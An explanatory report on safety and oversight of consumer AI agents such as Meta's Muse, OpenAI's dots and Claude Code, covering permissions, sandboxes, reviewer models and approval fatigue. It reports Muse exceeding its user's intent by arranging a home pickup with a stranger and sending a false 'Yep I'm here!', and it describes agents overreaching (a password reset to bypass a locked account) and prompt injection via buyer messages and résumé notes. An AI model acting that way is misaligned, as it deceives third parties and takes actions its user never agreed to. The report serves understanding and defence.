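# Safety and oversight of large numbers of AI agents acting for people

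## What delegated agents do and how they can cause harm

A delegated agent is an AI system that acts for a person, through that person's accounts or in their name, without the person spelling out each step. It might answer mail, book a table, pay a bill or change the code behind a website. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which replies to a question and waits for the next one, a delegated agent can keep working after its user closes the app and can start tasks that nobody asked for that day.

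Agents of this kind became a mass consumer product in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Muse on September 8. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed three weeks later with agents it calls dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists typical errands. One dot notices that an internet bill has gone up and looks for a better deal. Another finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to send an invoice. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he agreed. These agents appeal to people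 because they attend to things their users have missed. This also makes oversight difficult, because someone who overlooked a bill may well overlook a mistake in how the agent handled it.

### The loop

At the core of an agent is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. The model alone can only write. It cannot open a mailbox or press a button on a web page. For that it needs a harness, the ordinary software around a model that passes it information and carries out the actions it asks for. The two work in a cycle:

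1. The harness gives the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, such as a browser, a calendar or a mailbox.
2. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is one action that it requests through the harness. A tool call is itself a short piece of text: the name of a tool and the details that the tool needs, for example "send message", a recipient and the wording.
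3. The harness compares the call with whatever rules its programmers have set and, if nothing forbids it, carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result (a search result, a buyer's reply, an error notice) to the text and runs the model again.

Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that agents use the same language models as chatbots, and that running these models in a loop lets agents take steps while the user is not looking. The loop stops when the model makes no further tool call or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

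The model receives the user's instructions and strangers' words in the same form, as text in one growing document. The harness turns the model's text into actions, so a programmer can put a limit there that does not depend on the model's judgment. Lambert (2026) argues for this in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, drawing on the experience of building a personal assistant at home. A prohibition in the model's instructions is one influence among many, and it may be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. A rule in the harness's code is not lost this way, though it covers only the actions its programmer thought of.

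### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "sell my old keyboard". The agent might go through the loop as follows.

| Tool call | Access that the harness needs |
|---|---|
| Search the user's mail for the receipt, to learn the model and the price | Permission to read the mailbox, with a token from the mail service |
| Look up what similar keyboards sell for | A web browser, but no account |
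| Publish a listing with a photo and a price | Permission to post in the user's marketplace account, with the user's sign-in, and access to the photo |
| Read buyers' messages | Permission to read the marketplace inbox |
| Accept an offer | Permission to send messages in the user's name |
| Arrange a pickup | Permission to read the calendar and to see the home address |
| Check that the money has arrived | Permission to view the payment account, with a token from the bank or payment service |

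The four-word request set no minimum price and didn't say whether buyers may come to the house. The agent has to fill these gaps from context or ask the user. Some of its calls only read information, and a mistake in them may only waste time. Others change something outside the agent's computer. A user can take down a listing but can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. This happened to a Toronto man in September 2026, when Muse gave his address to the buyer of a similar keyboard.

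Each token or sign-in in the table is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets software act in an account. Consumer agents now hold quite powerful credentials. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager. American subscribers can also approve purchases in a feature called Wallet. Muse pays through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses.

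The credentials help determine the agent's permission scope, the set of actions and data that it is technically able or allowed to use. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, the scope of an agent in a company's workspace depends in practice on the permissions in the source system, the scopes of each app, the connectors an administrator has switched on, and the way the agent signs in. Two agents with identical instructions can therefore have access to quite different actions and data.

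Security engineers limit an agent's scope by an old rule called least privilege, which gives the agent only the permissions its present task needs. For the keyboard, that would mean access to one receipt rather than ten years of mail, and to messages about one listing rather than the whole inbox. Accounts often do not allow such narrow access. *gpt agent is standing by* quotes Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, who ran into this problem when looking into hiring a human assistant. Askell complains that under most existing arrangements, the assistant either has the power to defraud you or cannot do anything useful. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list", and tells Sataua that both the help and the risk depend on which keys you hand over. Withdrawing access is only a partial remedy.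 Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out in the same article that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within a second, and that withdrawing access later does not recover what it has already seen.

Another way to narrow an agent's scope is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. By default, Codex may read files, edit those under one chosen folder and run commands within those limits. For anything else, even a harmless request to a website, it must wait for the user's authorization. A sandbox suits programming because much of the work can happen inside it, but an agent selling a keyboard has to post a listing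 and send messages outside it.

### Four sources of harm

Harm can begin in four ways: the agent misunderstands its user, it exceeds its authority while pursuing the task, it is deceived by text it reads, or its own user tells it to do something wrong.

An agent can cause harm by misreading an instruction, even if it has no bad intention and breaks no rule. Suppose a user who owns a computer keyboard and an electric piano asks an agent to sell "the keyboard", meaning the computer keyboard, and the agent sells the piano. The agent had permission for every step, and each step would have been right if the user had wanted to sell the piano. Checking only whether the agent may post listings would not catch the mistake.

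An agent that exceeds its authority understands the user's goal but reaches it by means the user never agreed to. For example, if the user's marketplace account is locked, an agent that can read the user's mail might request a password reset and open the link to get back in, though nobody gave it permission. Trębacz and colleagues call this overeagerness, and their tests for it include unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. They trace the problem to the way developers optimize an agent to finish its user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. But persistence is also much of what makes an agent useful. The day before dots came out, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about its behavior. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent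 at completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized actions.

Other people can also deceive an agent into making mistakes. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly follows text in a page, message or file as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a would-be buyer could write, below a friendly question about the keys, that the seller's assistant should now forward the latest bank statement to confirm the seller's identity. The model reads this sentence in the same document as the user's request, and nothing in the text proves who has the right to give orders. A forged payment notice contains no instruction, but it can fool an agent much as it fools a human seller. Because an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version succeeds, errors caused by deception are harder to predict from past experience than honest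 misunderstandings.

Misuse by the agent's own user is a separate problem. A fraudster might have an agent advertise a keyboard that does not exist and write to five hundred buyers. The victims are third parties, people affected by an agent who are neither its user nor its provider. Asking the user to approve each message would not protect them, because the fraudster would approve them all. The cases that follow are mainly about misreading, overreach and deception, in which the user is one of the people at risk.

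Real incidents are not always easy to classify. An agent that gives out a home address may have assumed that "arrange a pickup" allowed it to, or it may have broken a rule against sharing the address in order to close a sale. The harm is the same either way, but preventing the first requires clearer instructions, while preventing the second requires a limit the agent cannot cross.

Harm can also come from what an agent produces, even if no single action is harmful. Much of what agents do ends in agent-composed output, meaning a finished product such as code, a document, a message or a proof. An agent may open only permitted files and run only permitted commands, and still write a program with a security hole that a thief finds six months later. In the keyboard sale, the agent might have approval to post a listing but promise the wrong model in it.

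### What small error rates mean for millions of users

By late October 2026, a month and a half after the launch, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The count had passed 11 million by November 9 (Ingham, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*, 2026), and Muse launched in Britain later that month (Hutchinson, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, 2026).

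Not everyone who creates a Muse account uses it regularly. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, in The Information, reports internal figures from some weeks after the launch that show more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way. Сизов reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily in October, and that Meta was building capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years. OpenAI describes the availability of dots by subscription plan rather than by number of users. Dots were first available on the more expensive plans. Since December 2 they have been open worldwide to subscribers on Plus, Pro and two business plans, and they are on by default for large organizations with ChatGPT Enterprise.

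A small calculation shows why these numbers matter. Suppose that 10 million agents each take 40 actions a day, and that one action in a million does harm:

10,000,000 agents × 40 actions = 400,000,000 actions a day

400,000,000 actions ÷ 1,000,000 = 400 harmful actions a day

If one action in a million is harmful, an agent that takes 40 actions a day would cause harm about once every 25,000 days, or 68 years. It would look almost perfect to any one user. Most users would never see a harmful action and would have every reason to stop watching, so their own experience is a poor guide to the overall risk. The provider, which sees all the agents, would face 400 new cases a day, or 146,000 a year.

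Both inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. If only the quarter of users who open Muse daily had active agents, the result would be 100 harmful actions a day. If all 10 million had active agents and one action in 100,000 did harm, it would be 4,000. The average also counts a misdirected dinner invitation the same as an emptied bank account. And harm may not occur at a steady rate. Millions of agents can run on the same model, so a single flaw, or a single malicious web page that many of them read, could cause a year's worth of harm in an afternoon.

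### Three kinds of safeguard

Developers can reduce the number in three broad ways. They can limit what an agent can do, check its actions and outputs, or ask for the user's attention.

Least privilege and sandboxes limit what agents can do. According to TechSpot, OpenAI also restricts dots to read-only tools when they do background research to find ways to help without being asked. These tools cannot send a message, change a connected app or control a browser.

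Checks happen when an agent proposes an action or delivers finished work. A program can run tests on code, for instance. For actions, a developer can add a reviewer model, a separate AI model that allows a proposed action, blocks it or passes it to the user. Trębacz and colleagues write that the reviewer in Codex weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects before it decides on a request to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act, and rules that users can write themselves.

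A check's miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. If a check with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% screened the 400 million daily actions in the earlier example, it would catch 360 of the 400 harmful actions and miss 40. It would also flag about 400,000 harmless actions, or roughly 1,100 for every harmful one it caught. Because harmful actions are so rare in this example, even a check with a low false alarm rate would mostly flag harmless ones.

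The user often decides whether a flagged action goes ahead, usually through a permission prompt, a request to approve the action before the agent takes it. Dots need approval for purchases and leave password changes to the user. OpenAI's workspace agents need a person's approval by default for actions that change data, but an agent's author can alter that setting. A prompt about the keyboard might show the seller the agent's message to the buyer, including the address, and wait for approval. The prompt protects the seller only if the seller reads it, and people who must approve many mostly harmless actions tend to pay less attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

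## Meta's Muse and the keyboard sale

On September 26, 2026, eighteen days after its launch, Muse agreed to sell a Toronto man's computer keyboard without his knowledge and sent the buyer to his building while he was out. Meta had published a long description of Muse's security on launch day. The harm involved no hacker and no failure of Meta's defenses, and Meta's review of the incident found no breach of the agent's privacy controls.

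### Muse's security design

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the system at launch. Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, writes that staff had used Muse since early 2026, and that letting it work unattended in their inboxes and calendars did not always go as planned. The team chose to assume that the agent may be under attack at any time, and to limit the damage an attack could do.

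Each user gets a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's servers and has its own browser, memory and storage. It holds the user's files and the credentials for any service they connect. Because the machines are separate, a mistake or an attack in one person's Muse should not reach another person's data.

Inside the virtual machine, Meta confines the agent to a second enclosure, the runtime cell. The cell holds the harness, the user's working files and the tools that Muse uses. It has its own file system and network connection, and the operating system blocks some requests from programs inside it. A program that gains full administrator rights inside the cell still has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The services that protect the user run outside the cell because the cell has to process web pages and messages from strangers.

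The credentials are also outside the cell, in a separate store. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains how the agent can use an account without holding its token. When the agent makes a request, a program outside the cell, the Sentinel, inserts the real token as the request leaves for the network. An attacker who tricks the agent might still get it to misuse the account, but could not make it reveal a token it never receives.

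All of the agent's contact with the outside world also passes through the Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. The Sentinel must approve network access and any action through a connector, which is a prepared link to a service such as email or Facebook. Separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injection and for what Meta calls frontier risk, the gravest dangers of advanced AI.

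Some actions also need the user's consent. Meta says that Muse checks with users before sensitive actions, as Constantin reports in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026). EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that sending email and making purchases are among the steps with separate checks. But users need to answer some prompts only once. For messages on Marketplace, Facebook's service for second-hand sales, they can choose "Allow Always", after which Muse sends replies without asking again. Users can also look through a record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do.

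Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for finding security flaws in this system, with a maximum of $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. The rewards cover ways to attack Muse, but nobody attacked it in the keyboard sale.

### The sale

Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, identifies the seller as Matt Robb, a content creator who reviews consumer technology and wanted to see whether Muse could do some of the bargaining for him. Meta had advertised this kind of use, saying in its launch announcement that Muse can "negotiate" on users' behalf (Winnipeg Free Press, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026).

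The keyboard was a Logitech MX Keys Mini. CSDN's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, an article from a Chinese site for software developers, gives the listed price as 15 Canadian dollars and recounts the conversation from screenshots Robb posted. Muse accepted a buyer's offer, which Robb later called "a lowball price". Muse told the buyer he would have to collect the keyboard, and they agreed on a time between 8 and 10 that evening. When the buyer asked for the address, Muse sent it.

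The buyer drove for half an hour and reached the building around 9:15 p.m. He sent several messages and took a photograph of the door. Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!" Nobody came down, and the buyer asked why the seller was wasting his time. He left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb learned of the sale late that night from a message in which Muse listed these events and said the false reply "is on me". Most of the exact times come from this message, which Robb posted as a screenshot. A model can get such details wrong, but these times are consistent with CSDN's account, in which the buyer waited about 20 minutes.

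The buyer also received an apology from Robb's account at 10:27. It said that something had come up, accepted the blame for the wasted trip and offered him the keyboard on another day. CSDN attributes the message to Robb, while Constantin reports that Muse told Robb it had sent an apology. If Muse wrote it, the agent gave the buyer an excuse that Robb had never made, and the buyer had no way of knowing. The buyer replied that he would not drive there again but would talk if Robb brought him the keyboard. The two men later made amends.

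Muse made a clearer mistake with another of Robb's items. He had set a minimum price, and Muse seems to have suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error when Grantham-Philips asked about it.

### What the seller had allowed

At first, nobody outside Meta could tell whether Muse had broken a rule. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out two days after the sale that the screenshots could mean either that Muse had overstepped its permissions or that it had acted on permissions Robb had given. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote that Meta had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there.

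Robb and Meta then reviewed the agent's activity and traced its behavior to the "Allow Always" permission, which Robb had granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace account. He had expected Muse to answer questions about the keyboard and check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. But the permission covered all replies, including a template that contained his address. EconoTimes and Grantham-Philips both report that he had supplied the address so that buyers could collect items, but EconoTimes reports that he gave it to Muse, while Grantham-Philips reports that he entered it in his Marketplace profile.

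Singleton said that Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". This is compatible with Robb's complaint. Meta looked at whether Muse had exceeded its permissions, and it had not. Robb objected to how broad those permissions were. By answering one prompt, he had allowed the agent both to tell people that a keyboard was still for sale and to tell a stranger where he lived and when to come.

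Robb also had to answer that prompt before there was a buyer, so he couldn't have known who would get the address, what they would pay or when they would come. A new prompt for every reply would have given him these facts but removed most of the benefit, since he was using Muse to avoid dealing with buyers. Sood suggests dividing decisions by their consequences. An agent could answer questions about availability and bargain within a range the seller has set, while the seller decides whether to share an address or invite someone over.

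Robb says Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer. That should help sellers who read it, though they will still give permission in advance for buyers they know nothing about. Robb told Muse never again to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Muse might not follow this instruction reliably, since it had already failed to keep to his minimum price. He later disconnected it from most of his apps, though he said he would consider using it again.

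In October, Meta introduced new models called Muse Wonder. In *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that Meta trained them to avoid sharing private information without permission. This training probably would not have stopped the message to the buyer, because the software had what looked like Robb's permission. Meta also designed the models to check with users before important actions, and it recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible. Those measures could have helped if the model or the harness classified an invitation to someone's home as important.

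### Why isolation did not help

Isolation keeps an agent away from data and systems it has no reason to use. In the keyboard sale, Muse used a marketplace inbox, a pickup address and an account, all of which Robb had given it for selling things.

Each of Meta's defenses dealt with some other danger. The virtual machine separated Robb's data from other people's, which nobody was trying to reach. The credential store hid his Facebook token from Muse, but Muse could send a message with the token without seeing it. The classifiers look for prompt injection, and a buyer's question about where to pick up a keyboard is an ordinary one. The Sentinel could have stopped the message, since all outside contact passes through it, but Robb had already given standing permission for Marketplace replies.

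Least privilege would have helped only partly. Meta could have kept the address from the agent while it answered questions about the keys. But someone has to give the buyer an address to arrange a pickup, so even an agent with the narrowest permissions for that job would have had it. The mistake was giving the address to this buyer that evening without Robb's agreement.

To catch such a mistake, a check has to consider what a message contains and who will receive it. Ordinary software can do some of this. For example, Meta could treat a home address much as it treats a credential. The agent would write a placeholder, and the Sentinel would fill in the address only after the seller had approved the buyer. The address could still leak, because an agent that can also read the user's mail may find it on an old receipt and type it out, or may describe the building in words.

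The message "Yep I'm here!" needed a different check. It revealed no true information, but Muse had no grounds for saying it. An accurate answer would also have been risky, because it would have told a stranger outside the building that Robb was away. The safe course was to contact Robb, or at least to make no claim about where he was.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, describes more exactly what went wrong with the address. Nissenbaum argues that each setting in which people share information, such as a clinic, a school or a shop, has norms about who may pass on what to whom, and that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where it was given. She therefore rejects a simple division of information into secret and public. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to discuss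 it with a specialist, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by telling the patient's employer the same fact.

In Nissenbaum's theory, a flow of information has five features: the person it is about, the kind of information, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the sender passes the information to the recipient. Changing a single feature can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The table applies the five features to the pickup address.

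| Feature | What a seller would normally expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Person it is about | The seller | Robb |
| Kind of information | An address where buyers can collect items | The address of the building where Robb lives |
| Sender | The seller, or a helper who carries out the seller's decision | Muse, through Robb's account |
| Recipient | A buyer whom the seller has accepted | A buyer whom Robb did not know about |
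| Condition | The seller has agreed to the price and the time, and someone will be there | Muse had agreed to the price and the time, and Robb was out |

Sellers on Marketplace give their addresses to strangers every day, so a filter that only searched messages for addresses could not have distinguished this message from ordinary ones. This message was different because Robb had not chosen the buyer or agreed to the visit. A check could detect that only by comparing the message with a record of the seller's decisions.

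Meta could reply that Robb set the condition himself by choosing "Allow Always". The theory cannot settle this alone, because it relies on what people in a setting expect, and people have had little time to form expectations about software that sells things for them. Older customs offer some guidance. If Robb had asked a friend to answer messages about the keyboard, he would probably have been surprised to learn that the friend had invited a buyer to his building without telling him. Robb warned that other users could misjudge the permission as he had. If many of them do, the prompt's wording does not match what people mean when they accept it.

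### The buyer and other third parties

The buyer had even less control than Robb. He saw no permission prompt, and he could not change any settings or see the record of Muse's actions. He drove there because of messages that appeared to come from Robb, and one of them kept him waiting for someone who was not there. All he could do was leave a bad rating, which counted against Robb, not Meta. A clearer prompt on the seller's phone will not give the next buyer any more control. A large company can at least block an agent, as Amazon did when it stopped Muse from shopping on its site.

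Robb lives in a building with security, but he told Grantham-Philips that he worried about a stranger turning up at the home of someone more vulnerable.

Many of the third parties affected by an agent never deal with it. Security researcher Veronica Rivera notes that an agent with access to an inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to this. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on internal instructions showing that Muse maps its users' contacts, including people who do not use Muse. Under contextual integrity, this is a problem even if the information never leaves the user's virtual machine. Someone who writes to a friend about an illness probably does not expect a company's software to add it to a profile.

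### Security flaws around the launch

Researchers and Meta's own engineers also found faults in the software meant to protect users. The most serious were in the virtual machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that engineers found several ways for a program to break out of its virtual machine and interact with the host computer or with other users' machines. According to a source at Meta, at least one of these flaws could have given an ordinary Muse user access to sensitive internal databases.

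Meta began an urgent effort to fix the flaws on August 27, less than two weeks before the launch. Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that the work took a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it may have continued after the launch. Engineers reduced the number of systems that the agents could reach and restricted their network connections. Koebler notes that a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual. But his source, a single anonymous employee, called the new protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson told Koebler that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe.

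A second flaw was in the Mac app, which Meta released on September 17. Four days later, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that a malicious program already running on a user's Mac could change a hidden setting to redirect the app's dictation traffic and capture the token that controls the user's Muse. Wardle used this method to obtain the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona. Meta fixed the app within a day by removing the setting. Singleton stressed that the flaw did not let anyone break in remotely, though Wardle answered that an attacker could trick a user into pasting the necessary command. The attack did not need to break the protections in the cloud, because someone with the stolen token could give the agent orders in the user's place.

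Fixing these flaws did not address the kind of permission that had led to the keyboard sale, and more complaints about access followed. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had monitored his Mac's notifications, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the connection was "entirely opt-in" and required users to switch on two separate settings. Aten said he had switched on neither. On October 2, Apple announced new controls for macOS because, it said, agents were gaining broad access to mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this.

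Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) is based on internal posts from November in which Meta employees described similar surprises. Muse usually sent one man messages about weather and tides for fishing. One day it added the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. He feared that the figures belonged to another user. If they did, the separation between users that the virtual machines are meant to maintain had failed. But Muse had also given people made-up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances too.

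Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She was certain she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but the receiving phone must decrypt them to show their text in notifications, where Muse could read it.

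## Permission prompts in Claude Code and what users do with them

Matt Robb answered one prompt, and Muse then sold his keyboard without asking him anything more. By contrast, until the summer of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, stopped for approval before almost every step that could change something. Its users have answered enough of these requests to show what people do when they get dozens of prompts.

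On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Manual approval is still available, and other agents still depend on it for their most serious actions, such as purchases made by dots.

### How the prompts work

In the manual setting, Claude Code asks for approval before every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A shell command is a line of text that tells the computer to run a program. Some only list the contents of a folder, while others can erase a disk, and people without training can't easily tell them apart.

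Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to correct the delivery dates on a shop's website. Claude Code can open and search the website's files without asking, because these actions change nothing. Before it edits a file or runs a test, it pauses and shows the programmer the proposed edit or command. The programmer can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and choose "don't ask again".

Users can also write allow rules in a settings file, and the harness then runs matching commands without a prompt. A narrow rule might cover only a program that formats code, while a broad one might cover every command that starts with "python". Because Claude Code can write Python programs, the broad rule lets it do nearly anything the user could do on that computer. A bypass mode turns the prompts off altogether.

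Many people use these shortcuts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that covered a whole language such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

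### The 93% approval rate

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic links these numbers to approval fatigue and suspects that many users click through by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users review prompts carefully, because most requests probably deserve approval. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses only that one will approve 99.9% of prompts. A second reviewer might refuse 70 prompts in 1,000 because he dislikes the agent's methods, yet approve the harmful one. He would look more careful, with an approval rate of 93%. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, since users refuse fewer prompts both when they stop reading and when the agent makes better proposals.

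A more suggestive figure from Anthropic is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are clearly willing to say no. But a plan gives a programmer more to disagree with than a single command does. Someone may reject a plan because it solves the problem clumsily, and have no reason to object to a command that lists some files.

### What changes with experience

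The approval rate also leaves out sessions that run without permission prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users give Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

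The first trend looks like declining care, as if people stop checking once they have seen the agent succeed many times. Anthropic instead concludes from the second trend that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step, so they can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, adds that manual approval was the default setting, so part of the shift away from it may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they get to know the product.

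Interruptions show that some experienced users are watching, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors they miss. A rate of 9% could come from users who catch nearly every error or from users who catch a few of many. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those whom the agent disappointed early have probably stopped using it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is likely higher, because people tend to overrate their own diligence. But 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents while they are working, and 52.3%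 said they check the result afterwards. One interviewee said that close review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Many users, then, probably read prompts less carefully and watch the agent's work more. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the agent can do. Robb could not take back his address, but a programmer who notices an unwanted edit can usually restore the file, since programmers routinely keep earlier versions.

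### How often people notice a harmful action

Researchers can count the harmful actions people miss if they plant those actions themselves. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

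The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue from the session also can't explain why about five in six approved a dangerous command near the beginning. Some may have brought the habit of clicking through prompts from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have thought that nothing in a test environment needed protecting. Programmers working on their own projects have more to lose and would probably catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figure to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The software developer Simon Willison nevertheless finds the announcement's basic point convincing. He writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not make them behave safely.

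People with no technical background did better in an experiment that described each action in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analyzed results from 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond anything the user had requested, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people assigned to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

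These conditions made overreach easier to catch. The session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the prompts were for something out of bounds, so participants had no time to get used to a long run of harmless requests. They still approved two in five of the overreach actions. They may have wanted some of the actions they approved. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

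Approval is harder still when somebody has tampered with the agent, because the user relies on that agent to describe the situation. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people three realistic tasks each, with an agent that the researchers had manipulated. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate, but a hidden note in a résumé altered the agent's ranking. The participants were mostly well educated and used AI often. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

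Among people who had seen only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong. A small warning beside every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. Across the study, only 2.7% could describe what had gone wrong. Participants rated a task about a medical report as the most dangerous, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. Those with technical expertise noticed slightly less than the others, although the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. These participants judged an agent's answers rather than approving its actions one by one, so the percentages are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. They suggest, however, that a warning can interrupt people without showing them what is wrong.

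A user can also read a request carefully but not know enough to judge it. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine that they were training a personal assistant. For each of 20 requests, participants decided which data the assistant could share and whether their answer should apply in the future. Five of the requests included data that the task did not need. Participants shared this data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was not. Greater care would help people refuse to share data they know is unnecessary, but to recognize such data, they would need to know what information a travel site or a tax program requires.

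Wu and colleagues also built a program to predict people's answers, so that an assistant could eventually decide for them. It combines a participant's past decisions with those of similar people. The program predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% when limited to its most confident predictions. When it had no record of the person's past decisions, it predicted 66.9% correctly.

"Correctly" here means that the program agreed with the participant. If a person shares too much, a program that imitates them accurately will too. Salerno and colleagues similarly advise designers of programs that learn from approvals not to treat a series of approvals as a settled preference, because the user may only have been tired.

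### Forty prompts a day

Suppose an agent shows its user 40 permission prompts a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. If the user reads one prompt in ten carefully, refuses it if it is harmful, and approves the rest unread, they will approve a harmful prompt about once every 28 days on average.

40 prompts ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 harmful prompts a day, or one every 25 days

0.04 × 9/10 = 0.036 harmful approvals a day, or one about every 28 days

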